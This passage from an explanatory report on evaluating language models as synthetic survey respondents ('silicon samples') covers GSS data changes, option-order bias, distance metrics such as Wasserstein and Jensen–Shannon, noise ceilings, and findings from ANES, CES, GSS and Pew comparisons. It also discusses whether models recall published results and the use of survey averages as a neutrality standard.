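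A persona can't be more detailed than the survey file it is built from, and the public GSS file became less detailed in 2024. NORC explains that advances in statistical methods have made it easier to identify respondents. It therefore merged some answer categories and moved other variables to restricted files, which researchers have to request.

| Trait | Change in the public 2024 GSS data |
|---|---|
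| Race | The first release had six categories and combined all Asian groups. A later release has 13. Some further detail on race and family origin is restricted. |
| Region | There are fewer categories for where people live now and where they lived at 16. The size of the place they live in is restricted. |
| Religion | There are fewer categories of denomination. The branch of Judaism and the names of smaller denominations are restricted. |
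| Hispanic origin and citizenship | There are fewer categories for both. |

The change also affects older respondents. According to the GSS codebook, the usual variable names now hold the reduced categories for all years, and the more detailed categories for 1972 to 2022 are stored under names such as REGION_7222. A script written for an older release could therefore give a respondent from 1990 a vaguer persona than before. The tester can fix this by switching to the detailed variable, but it has no data for people interviewed in 2024.

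Merging categories lowers the best accuracy a model can reach. Suppose two religious groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 40 percent of the other answer yes to a yes/no item. A model given each person's group can predict "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, which is right 80 and 60 percent of the time, or 70 percent overall. If the file combines the groups, the best prediction is "yes" for everyone, which is right 60 percent of the time. A tester who compares a model's accuracy on the 2022 and 2024 surveys could mistake this loss of detail for a decline in the model.

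### Prompting the model and reading its answer

The order of the options affects models more than it should. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the American Community Survey in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for the longest questions. They measured each model's preference for the letter A:

A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1 ÷ number of options

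A model that responded only to the content would have an A-bias (a tendency to choose whichever answer is labelled A) of zero, because each answer is listed under A equally often. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Researchers usually correct for this by averaging the model's answers over the different orders. People are also sensitive to order, but their answers are normally collected in one fixed order, so the correction applies only to the model's answers.

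The tester must also choose how to get a distribution of answers from the model. Meister and colleagues compared three methods: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, having it write 30 answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages directly. They measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer.

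| How the tester reads the distribution | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 |
| 30 written answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| No model, equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did much worse than an equal split across the answers when scored on the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, and much better when it stated percentages. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The letter probabilities were far from the correct odds, even though the prompt gave them.

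The percentages a model states may not match how it answers, so they aren't simply the better measure. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, prompted three models to predict the opinions of national groups in the World Values Survey. For 37 percent of the questions, the option the model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it had to answer. A tester who wants to know whether a model can describe public opinion should ask for percentages. Someone building a silicon sample needs to know how the synthetic respondents will answer, and a good score for stated percentages doesn't show that.

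### Measuring the distance

The simplest score compares each synthetic respondent with the person it was modeled on:

individual accuracy = number of people whose answer the model gave ÷ number of people

Other scores compare whole distributions. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's shares P and the human shares Q are from their average, M:

M(*i*) = (P(*i*) + Q(*i*)) ÷ 2

JSD = ½ × sum of P(*i*) × log₂(P(*i*) ÷ M(*i*)) + ½ × sum of Q(*i*) × log₂(Q(*i*) ÷ M(*i*))

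The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no answers. It ignores the order of the options, so if every respondent answers "too little," a model that always outputs "about right" and one that always outputs "too much" both get a divergence of 1, though the first is arguably closer.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, W. It is the smallest amount of "moving" that would turn one distribution into the other, where shifting 10 percent of the answers by one option costs 0.1 and shifting them by two options costs 0.2. For ordered options, it equals the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. Their representativeness score turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

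score = average over items of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)]

N is the number of ordered options, so N − 1 is the largest possible distance. The formula assumes equal steps between neighboring options, as averaging a numbered scale does.

This method also requires the answer options to be in the right order. The GSS interviewer offers "too much, too little, or about the right amount," but "about the right amount" belongs in the middle of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues number the options from first to last, except that a final hedging answer such as "Neither" gets the average position of the others. A tester who numbered the GSS options as the interviewer reads them, without a similar exception, would treat "too much" and "too little" as adjacent.

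Researchers haven't settled on one measure. The 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists used at least eight between them, including accuracy, squared differences between averages, and several distances between distributions. In Libovický's tests, the squared difference and a measure related to Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated at only 0.47, so a setup can score well on one and poorly on the other.

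### One model, two wordings

Suppose a model answers "too little" 60 percent of the time, "about right" 28 percent and "too much" 12 percent. The human figures below are rounded but close to the 2010 GSS results.

| | "Assistance to the poor" | "Welfare" |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers (too little / about right / too much) | 65 / 25 / 10 | 25 / 35 / 40 |
| Gap in "too little" | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gap in "too little" plus "about right" | 0.02 | 0.28 |
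| W, the sum of the gaps | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Representativeness score, 1 − W ÷ 2 | 0.965 | 0.685 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.002 | 0.114 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but its score falls from nearly perfect to poor. Numbering the options in the interviewer's order would raise the lower score to 0.825 and hide half of the gap. Against the 2025 AP-NORC poll on "assistance for those in need," which split 54/22/22, the model scores 0.923.

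For comparison, the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested scored between 0.66 and 0.82 against groups defined by political ideology, and each model's scores for its best and worst groups typically differed by less than 0.05. Because these scores average many items, a serious mismatch on one item can go unnoticed. Switching the wording of this item would change a 100-item average by only 0.003. But if the wording of many of the chosen items shifts answers in the same political direction, the errors will not average out.

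Individual accuracy can rank models differently from representativeness. A model that answers "too little" for everyone matches the answers of 65 percent of the people asked about the poor, but its representativeness score is only 0.775. A model that draws its answers at random from 60/28/12 has a representativeness score of 0.965 but matches individuals' answers only 47 percent of the time. A tester would therefore prefer the first model for predicting individuals and the second for describing the public.

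### The noise ceiling

Even a model that knew the true distribution of opinion would not score exactly 1, because the survey's own percentages vary by chance. The expected score of such a model, for a random sample of *n* people, is approximately:

noise ceiling ≈ 1 − 0.8 ÷ ((N − 1) × √n) × sum of √(F × (1 − F))

F stands for each running total except the last, here 0.65 and 0.90. About 1,650 people in the 2024 GSS would have received each wording, which gives a ceiling of 0.992. For the 185 Asian American and Pacific Islander respondents in the main sample, or about 92 per wording, the ceiling would be 0.968 if their true split was also 65/25/10. If unequal weights reduced the 92 people to an effective sample size of 50, the ceiling would fall to 0.956. In that case, a model that scored 0.965 against this group would have done as well as anyone could expect.

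Randomness in a model's answers also lowers the best score it can achieve. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn from the exact human distribution would still have an average total variation error of 0.115 because the sample is small. GPT-4's error of 0.278 with this method is therefore partly due to the list having only 30 answers.

Individual accuracy is also limited because people may answer differently when asked again. These changes can cancel out in the overall percentages, but they make each person's answer hard to predict. In the earlier example of Converse's account, where 40 percent of people never change their answer and the rest flip a coin, the best possible model correctly predicts all of the 40 percent and half of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent.

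Testers can allow for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the ceiling. A model with 60 percent accuracy then scores 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86. That score is high partly because a coin flip would be right half the time. The model has covered only half the distance between guessing and the best possible result, since (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.50.

Dividing accuracy by the ceiling can also change which items a model seems to be good at. If accuracy is 60 percent on an item with a ceiling of 80 percent, and 55 percent on one with a ceiling of 60 percent, the adjusted scores are 0.75 and 0.92. The model now looks better on the second item, where people's answers are mostly noise.

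The ceiling is hard to measure. One estimate is the share of people who repeat their answer in a second interview, but this can be too low. If everyone gives their usual answer nine times out of ten, two interviews agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. A model that always gave the usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time, so its adjusted score would be 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The interval between interviews also matters, because people may remember their earlier answer after a week and may have changed their minds after two years.

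No such adjustment corrects for bias. With the full GSS sample, the ceilings for the "poor" and "welfare" wordings are 0.992 and 0.991, so dividing each score by its ceiling leaves the gap between the two scores at about 0.28.

### Why even splits flatter a model

A model that gives each answer a third of the probability, whatever the question, scores 0.725 against the "poor" wording and 0.925 against the "welfare" wording. The 60/28/12 model scores only 0.685 against the "welfare" wording, but both models average 0.825 over the two wordings.

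The reason is that the public is divided more evenly on welfare. Researchers measure evenness with normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every answer is equally common:

normalized entropy = −(sum of P(*i*) × log P(*i*)) ÷ log N

It is 0.78 for the "poor" answers and 0.98 for the "welfare" answers. Any model whose answers are split almost evenly will appear to represent evenly divided groups best.

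Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real tests. In the census data, answers split nearly evenly on some questions, such as a person's sex, and unevenly on others, such as whether someone gave birth in the past year. After averaging over the order of the options, the researchers found that models without instruction training gave nearly even answers to every question. Instruction-trained models varied more, but their answers were still closer on average to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the human data most closely, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

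Part of this comes from the correction for answer order. Suppose a model always picks A, whatever answer A stands for. Averaging its choices over all orders removes this false preference, but it also gives every answer the same share. The model then looks like an evenly divided population, even though its choices contain no information about its opinions.

The same pattern appeared in the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. They had reported that models without instruction training best matched moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, and that models in general matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Within each category, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers and the poorly matched groups had the least evenly spread. This is a simpler explanation than the training text containing more from moderates than from widows.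 It doesn't account for every model, since three of the largest chat models did not follow the pattern before the correction for order.

Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a newer, openly available American model, to state percentages for World Values Survey questions without giving it a persona. They ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's answers there matched the model's percentages. Mongolia came second, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and models tend to state percentages that are more even than human answers, which could explain the match. Liu and colleagues don't rule out a real similarity of opinion, but the ranking is weak evidence of one.

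Letter probabilities from instruction-trained models often have the opposite problem when the tester presents the options in only one order. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average entropy of these probabilities was between 0.17 and 0.51, compared with 0.77 for people and 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages. Such models will tend to look closest to groups whose members mostly agree, provided the model picks the same answer as the group. In either case, a ranking of groups can depend more on how evenly each group is divided than on what its members think.

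### How answers hang together

All of these scores treat each item separately, so a model can do well on them while getting the relationships between opinions wrong. Suppose 40 percent of the public favors both gun permits and higher taxes, 40 percent favors neither, 10 percent favors only gun permits, and 10 percent favors only higher taxes. Half the public then favors each policy, and the correlation between the two opinions is 0.6. If a model's synthetic respondents are spread equally over the four combinations, half of them also favor each policy, so the model gets a perfect score on both items even though its correlation is zero.

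Relationships between answers matter to anyone who combines items into a scale. If a model matched the distribution of answers to each of the four racial resentment items but generated each answer independently of the others, Cronbach's alpha would be zero and the total would not measure any common attitude.

Libovický tested for the problem by asking each of four fairly small models 143 World Values Survey questions in a single long conversation. He repeated this many times and treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers and combined their differences from the human correlations into a "self-correlation distance." This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering matched average American answers about as well as other Western countries do, but its self-correlation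 distance from Americans was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated, as if each simulated person followed a rigid ideology. A Llama model was further from the American averages but closer to the American correlations, with a distance of 1.29.

The result depends on treating repeated conversations as if they were different people. The model had no persona, so the conversations differed only by chance and by the model's earlier answers. Having those answers in the conversation may exaggerate consistency, because the model may match its later answers to them.

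Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, avoided this by comparing groups. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, both with persona prompts and with versions of a model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. The trained versions came closer to the human answers on individual items. The persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method came close to the human pattern. Each correlation is calculated from only ten pairs of group averages, so the small advantage for persona prompts is weak evidence. The correlations also describe differences between groups, so a model could match them without reproducing how opinions combine within one person.

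Testers usually ask a silicon sample each question in a new conversation, which makes the problem worse because only the persona connects a synthetic respondent's answers. Two opinions can then be correlated only as far as the listed traits predict both. People of the same age, race, region and religion still differ in ways that affect many answers at once, and a persona built from a data file with fewer categories leaves out more of those differences.

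## What tests against these surveys have found

Language models typically miss national survey percentages by 5 to 15 points. They are less accurate for groups and individuals, largely because their simulated answers follow party and ideology more closely than people's answers do. Survey error can explain some of the misses on national percentages, but little of this exaggerated link to politics.

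### Early tests on the ANES

Lisa Argyle and colleagues built their 2023 silicon samples with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They turned ANES respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020 into short first-person descriptions that included party and ideology, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each person voted. The predicted votes correlated with the respondents' own at 0.90 or higher in all three years. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so a rule based only on party would also do well.

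The 2020 totals show that a model's error can be hard to separate from a survey's. Trump got 47.2 percent of GPT-3's two-party votes and 41.2 percent of the ANES respondents', a gap that Argyle and colleagues treated as a mild bias against Biden in the model. But Trump's official share was 47.7 percent. If Trump supporters were less willing to take part in the ANES than Biden supporters of the same description, GPT-3's result may have been accurate for the public but counted as an error. If the sample contained too many Democrats, GPT-3 should have predicted Democratic votes for them, and its total was close to the official result by chance.

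In a more critical test published in 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, 30 times each, and rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The model's average rating of each group fell within one standard deviation of the ANES average, which is a lenient threshold because people's ratings vary widely.

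Bisbee and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how strongly each trait, such as age or party, is associated with warmer ratings among people who are otherwise alike. The estimates from ChatGPT differed significantly from those from the ANES in 48 percent of cases. In 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all cases, the direction was reversed, as when a trait associated with warmer ratings in the ANES was associated with colder ones in ChatGPT's answers.

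The model's answers also varied too little. Among party supporters, the gap between ratings of their own party and the other party had a standard deviation of 31.4 points in the ANES and 16.1 in the ChatGPT data. Random error in people's answers increases the ANES figure, but it would have to make up about three-quarters of the ANES variance to explain the difference. Based on the ChatGPT data, a study would need only 33 people to detect a change in partisan hostility since 2012, compared with about 300 based on the ANES.

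Models newer than GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 still exaggerate how closely people's answers follow their party. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the profiles of people who had answered 14 policy questions in an earlier online study. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in the model's answers as in the people's. Within each party, the model's answers were less than half as spread out as the people's. The model answered all 14 questions at once, which may have contributed to these differences by letting it keep its answers consistent.

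### Tests on the CES

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested about 30 models, many of them small, on the 2021 CES. Each model played the part of 17,673 respondents and answered 30 policy questions on abortion, guns, immigration and other issues. The table shows how often a model's answer matched the respondent's, and by how many points its simulated support for a policy typically differed from the real level.

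| Model | Individual answers correct, percent | Median error, all respondents | Median error, Democrats | Median error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 | 24.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.0 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.9 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 23.9 |

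For most models, the error for all respondents is smaller than the error for either party, because the models tend to portray Democrats as too liberal and Republicans as too conservative, and these mistakes partly cancel. A tester who looked only at the national figure would miss these mistakes.

Shor and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku made 35 percent fewer errors than a rule that always gives the majority answer. Their figures imply that this rule is right only 57 percent of the time, which seems low for a list that includes background checks for gun buyers, a policy most people support. They may have used a single majority answer for all 30 questions. Using the majority answer to each question would have made the rule harder to beat.

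Supporters of silicon samples often suggest using them for groups that are hard to survey. Shor and colleagues conclude that models fail at this and give Black Republicans as an example, but their GPT-3.5 results are mixed. The model's average error was smaller for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for white Republicans (29.0 points), but it picked the correct majority on half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83 percent for white Republicans.

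Some of that difference could come from the survey, which included only 121 Black Republicans. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 9 points, so the CES may show the wrong majority on close issues. Misrecorded traits probably matter less, because at the 0.1 percent error rate that Ansolabehere and colleagues found for citizenship, about six of the 121 would be Black Democrats or white Republicans who ticked the wrong box.

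Shor and colleagues also shuffled the order of the traits in 200 respondents' profiles 100 times. GPT-3.5's estimate of public support varied by 10 points or more on 13 of the 30 issues, and by almost 20 points on one abortion question. Some of this variation would probably also appear if the model answered identical prompts again. The CES can't have caused any of it, because the comparison doesn't involve the human answers.

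Models may be better at describing a group than at imitating its members. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 questions from the 2022 CES and 20 groups defined by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, GPT-4o mini answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, stated the group's percentages once. The stated percentages were closer to the human distribution in 77 percent of the 1,680 comparisons. Their average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly half that of the imitated answers. When imitating, the model often gave the same answer all 20 times.

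This fits Meister and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 does best when it states percentages. But the comparison puts imitation at some disadvantage, because all 20 answers came from the same three-trait persona. Real members of a group also differ in age, religion and other traits, and a silicon sample with fuller personas would vary more.

Gong and colleagues found slightly larger errors for conservative groups and no reliable difference by race or gender. They caution that the CES may not show what people really believe. They also note that GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023, seven months after the CES released the answers, so the model may have seen published results.

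### Tests on GSS questions

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues got one of the most favorable results. An AI interviewer talked to about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and GPT-4o then used each transcript to answer GSS questions as that person. Its answers matched the participants' answers 69 percent of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model was 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. With only demographic traits, it was 71 percent as accurate as they were.

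The participants answered GSS questions but were not GSS respondents, so NORC's sampling and nonresponse do not affect this score. Their answers also could not have been in the model's training data. But the result depends on the interviews, which most survey files don't include.

Models given only the traits in the GSS file predict answers no better than simple statistical methods. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the age, sex, race, education, region, ideology and party of GSS respondents from 2016 to 2024 and tested them on 10 questions. A lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits was right 58.9 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the table when it gave probabilities for each answer, and Llama 3.1 8B was about 8 to 9 points worse. A logistic regression reached 62.2 percent.

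The lookup table and the regression had an advantage because Chen and colleagues fitted them to other respondents in the same GSS rounds. Their predictions could therefore reflect anything peculiar to the survey, such as how many people choose "it depends" when a web page shows it, while the language models had to predict such things without this fitting. This makes the result weaker evidence against the models' grasp of public opinion, but not against their usefulness, because anyone who already has the GSS data can build the table.

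The models did much better on overall distributions. When they gave probabilities, their distributions were very close to the human ones, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.011 and 0.023. Their errors were mainly in how answers differed between groups. Ideology explained about 10 percent of the variation in people's views on gender roles but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, it explained 1.5 percent among people and up to 67 percent in the models.

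Some of this exaggeration comes from asking for one answer per person. Suppose 60 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives hold a view, and the two groups are the same size. Ideology then explains 4 percent of the variation. A model that has these percentages right but gives each person's most likely answer will assign the view to every liberal and no conservative, so ideology will explain 100 percent of the variation in its answers. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found a typical excess of 3 to 10 percentage points even when the models gave probabilities. Their result also suggests that the banks example is extreme.

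The GSS itself can't account for the larger gaps. Applying the survey weights would change the share of variation in people's answers that group traits explain by at most 0.7 points. Random error in those answers hides part of the role of ideology, but not enough to account for the gaps. Even if only 40 percent of the variation in answers about banks reflected real attitudes, ideology would explain 3.75 percent of the variation in those attitudes (1.5 ÷ 0.4).

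Bang and colleagues found the same tendency in the correlations between opinions, using 12 questions and 856 respondents from the 2024 GSS. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as redistribution and abortion, were 2.4 times as strongly correlated in Qwen3.8-27B's answers as in people's, and 3.2 times as strongly in Gemma 4 26B's. The correlations in two random halves of a human sample differ far less. Random error in people's answers, which weakens correlations, is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two models' answers were about as noisy as people's or noisier when Bang and colleagues measured this on another survey.

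Making the models answer more randomly weakens the correlations but also makes their answers less stable than people's. In a study that asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8 percent of answers moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, such as more randomness or instructions to be diverse, 15 to 18 percent of Qwen's answers did. Someone using these synthetic respondents to study opinion change would find about twice as much change as people showed.

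### When individual and overall accuracy diverge

A prompt change that improves a model's agreement with individual respondents can make its overall distribution of answers less accurate. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 GSS respondents to two vaccine questions from 2022. In one experiment, they rewrote a casual prompt in a formal style and listed the person's traits as labeled fields. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the new prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals but moved its overall distribution further from the human one.

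That result is narrower than the title suggests. Of the 17 clear changes in the models' distributions, 15 were improvements, and both exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this question. The result is still a reason to check both kinds of accuracy, especially because the same change brought the other two models' distributions closer to the human one.

The models' errors before any such change were much larger. Of the respondents, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4 mini assigned "agree" to every respondent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned "disagree" to 34 percent. None of the three models assigned the neutral answer to more than 5 percent.

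The survey may explain part of this gap. Huang and Lee point to research in which most people who chose a neutral answer had no opinion. If that is true here, the models were wrong to give these people an opinion. The GSS scale doesn't distinguish them from people with a middling view. The 340 respondents also came from a web follow-up that only 38 percent of eligible people completed. People who distrust vaccines may be less willing to answer a second survey, so 4 percent is probably too low for the public, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

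### Do the errors depend on the survey?

Pew's surveys are a useful comparison because Pew recruits its panel randomly, unlike YouGov, and runs it separately from NORC. Aaron Smith (2026) reports in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* that synthetic respondents modeled on individual people reproduced Pew's results poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has an interest in showing that interviews are still necessary, but its findings agree with those from the CES and GSS.

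Language models make larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats in data from YouGov, the GSS and Pew, so a fault in YouGov's panel can't explain the pattern. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed Republicans' answers by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale and Democrats' by 0.60.

A bias that the surveys share could explain part of the models' lower accuracy for Republicans. Republicans who agree to be surveyed may trust institutions more than other Republicans do. If so, a model that predicted all Republicans' views accurately would seem too skeptical about vaccines when compared with the surveys, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in that direction. But GPT-5.4 mini overstated how favorable people were to vaccines and was also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, so part of the gap must come from the models themselves.

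### Do models respond to wording as people do?

If a model's answers changed with the wording as people's do, a tester could compare its answers with people's on either version of a question. The tester could also use the model to try out questions before a survey.

In 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models respond to changes in survey questions as people do. They used pairs of questions that differ in a way known to affect people's answers, such as the order of the options or whether there is a middle option. They also made changes that people mostly ignore, such as typing errors. The nine models generally failed to respond as people do, especially those trained further on human feedback. Even when a model's answers moved in the same direction as people's, they often moved in response to typing errors too, so the match is weak evidence that the model shares the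 human bias.

All nine models are now old, and newer evidence is more favorable, though it concerns framing rather than question wording. Bang and colleagues used an experiment by Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo, in which people read a news item about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before giving their views on government spending. A news item moved people's opinions on its own subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen3.8-27B largely reproduced the pattern of which items affected which opinions, with a correlation of 0.85, but its average effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and Gemma's was 0.45.

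Bang and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by giving each synthetic respondent stable personal views that differed from the party line, but the effects were still three to five times too large. Such a model could help a researcher guess which of several messages will move opinion most, but not by how much. Its training data might also have included the experiment, since Hopkins and Mummolo published it in 2017.

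The GSS welfare experiment is so widely described that a model that favors "assistance to the poor" over "welfare" by 44 points may have learned the result from its training text. NORC's experiments on showing or hiding a third answer would be a better test, because they are less well known and their effects vary a lot between questions.

Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Huang and Lee describe the models' accuracy on survey experiments as similar to that of pooled forecasts from thousands of lay people. Predicting an experiment's result is a fairer test than predicting the percentage of people who hold a view, because the result is a difference between two groups, and survey bias that both groups share cancels out.

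Models' answers also depend on parts of the prompt that have no equivalent in a human survey. Huang and Lee replaced an exact family income with the income bracket from the questionnaire. On vaccine safety, this moved GPT-5.4 mini's answer distribution further from the human one and Claude Sonnet 4.6's closer to it, by similar amounts. The strongest recent models seem less sensitive to the wording of the instructions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2's errors under two versions of the instructions correlated at 0.94, almost the same as for two runs of the same version. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the correlation between versions was 0.82.

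### Do models predict opinion or recall published results?

Most of these tests used surveys whose results were public before developers trained the models. Shor and colleagues chose the 2021 CES partly because they were fairly sure that every model's training data covered that year. Recalling published percentages can greatly improve a model's scores for whole populations. Recall is less of a concern for individual accuracy, because a model can't use those percentages to work out which Democrat gave an unusual answer.

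The best test of this is to use polls that took place after training. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compares 16 models on 961 older survey questions and on 250 questions from polls conducted between October 1 and November 6, 2026, after all the models had been trained. The models had no access to web search. The study expresses their accuracy as the size of a random sample with the same average error:

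worth in respondents = average variance of one person's answer ÷ model's average squared error

On a question that splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 100 people typically misses by 4.9 points, so a model with that average error is worth 100 respondents. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | 21 GSS questions | Range over six other survey programs | 149 new U.S. poll questions |
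|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 13–79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11–40 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 12–36 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 12–38 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 5–12 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.2's result on the GSS looks like recall. Its worth of 345 means it typically misses by only 2.6 points on a 60/40 question, and showing or hiding a third answer option can move a GSS result by far more than that. A model that understood public opinion but had never seen GSS figures would probably miss by more, because it couldn't know the survey's quirks.

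GSS questions repeat for decades and many answers change slowly, so a model that remembers an older round could do nearly as well as one that memorized the round in the test. When a poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents. The evidence is also limited to 21 GSS questions, and the new polls cover different subjects, many of them related to the 2026 election. For GPT-6 Astra, the drop from 56 to 44 is too small to show much recall.

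The new polls also show that models can predict results they haven't seen. The 16 models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on all 250 questions, and they ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys. If the older scores had come mostly from memorized results, they would not predict the new ones well.

Models predict poll results more accurately when a question has been asked before. In five weekly polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, the best model was about as accurate as a random sample of 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one poll, and 28 respondents on questions that appeared only once. A sample of 28 typically misses by about 9 points on a question that splits 60/40. That is useful when nothing else is known, but much less accurate than an ordinary poll.

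Errors in the new polls explain only a little of the models' inaccuracy. Claude Fable 5.2's worth of 54 on the U.S. questions implies that it typically misses by 6.7 points on a 60/40 question. If the polls are typically off by 3 points, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, then the model is typically off from the truth by √(6.7² − 3²), or about 6 points.

A few misses were also much larger than the average. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's total squared error. Comparing Claude's answers with another model's is a poor way to find those questions, because when Claude missed a percentage by more than 5 points, GPT-6 Astra, the second-best model, was wrong in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

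## Public opinion as a standard of neutrality or correct opinion

Predicting what Americans think is a factual task, and researchers can use surveys to score how well a model does it. They also use the same surveys to judge the opinions that models themselves express. They can then easily treat the survey average as a standard of neutrality, or even of correct opinion, instead of a description of the public, but a survey cannot establish that the average view is neutral or correct.

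### How 46 CES answers become a political scale

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 41 models and about 60,000 respondents to the 2022 CES on a single political scale. They chose 46 questions on subjects such as abortion, guns, health care and policing. They told each model to pretend to be a U.S. voter and asked whether it supported or opposed each proposal.

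To turn 46 answers into one score, they used principal component analysis, which gives each item a weight (*w*) and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + w₄₆ × answer₄₆

Analysts normally subtract the average answer to each item from each respondent's answer, so the average respondent scores zero. The method then finds the weights that make respondents' scores vary as much as possible. Items whose answers tend to go together get large weights, and in American surveys these are mostly items that divide the parties. Analysts add the political label afterwards, based on the average scores of about −3 for strong Democrats and +4.2 for strong Republicans, so they don't have to decide in advance which answers are left-wing.

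This score, the first principal component, explains 32 percent of the variation in the answers. If every pair of items had the same correlation *r*, the share explained for *k* items would be:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The score explains 32 percent of the variation across the 46 items, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.3 between items. That is enough to show a common political dimension, but 68 percent of the variation remains unexplained, so two people with the same score can disagree on many of the issues.

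All 41 models scored below zero. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo and a few others were further left than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

Zero is only one possible center. Aldahoul and colleagues also report results on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. On that scale there are at least three candidates:

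| Possible center | Position |
|---|---|
| The median voter | About 0.30 |
| The average respondent (3 ÷ 7.2) | About 0.42 |
| Halfway between strong Democrats and strong Republicans | 0.50 |

The comparison is rough, because the median comes from scores calculated issue by issue. Still, a model at 0.35 would be right of the median voter and left of the other two centers.

Aldahoul and colleagues call the CES a "gold-standard nationally-representative sample" of voters, but YouGov matches volunteers to a target list, and the CES covers adults whether or not they vote. The phrase also describes only the sample, and the scale depends just as much on the questions.

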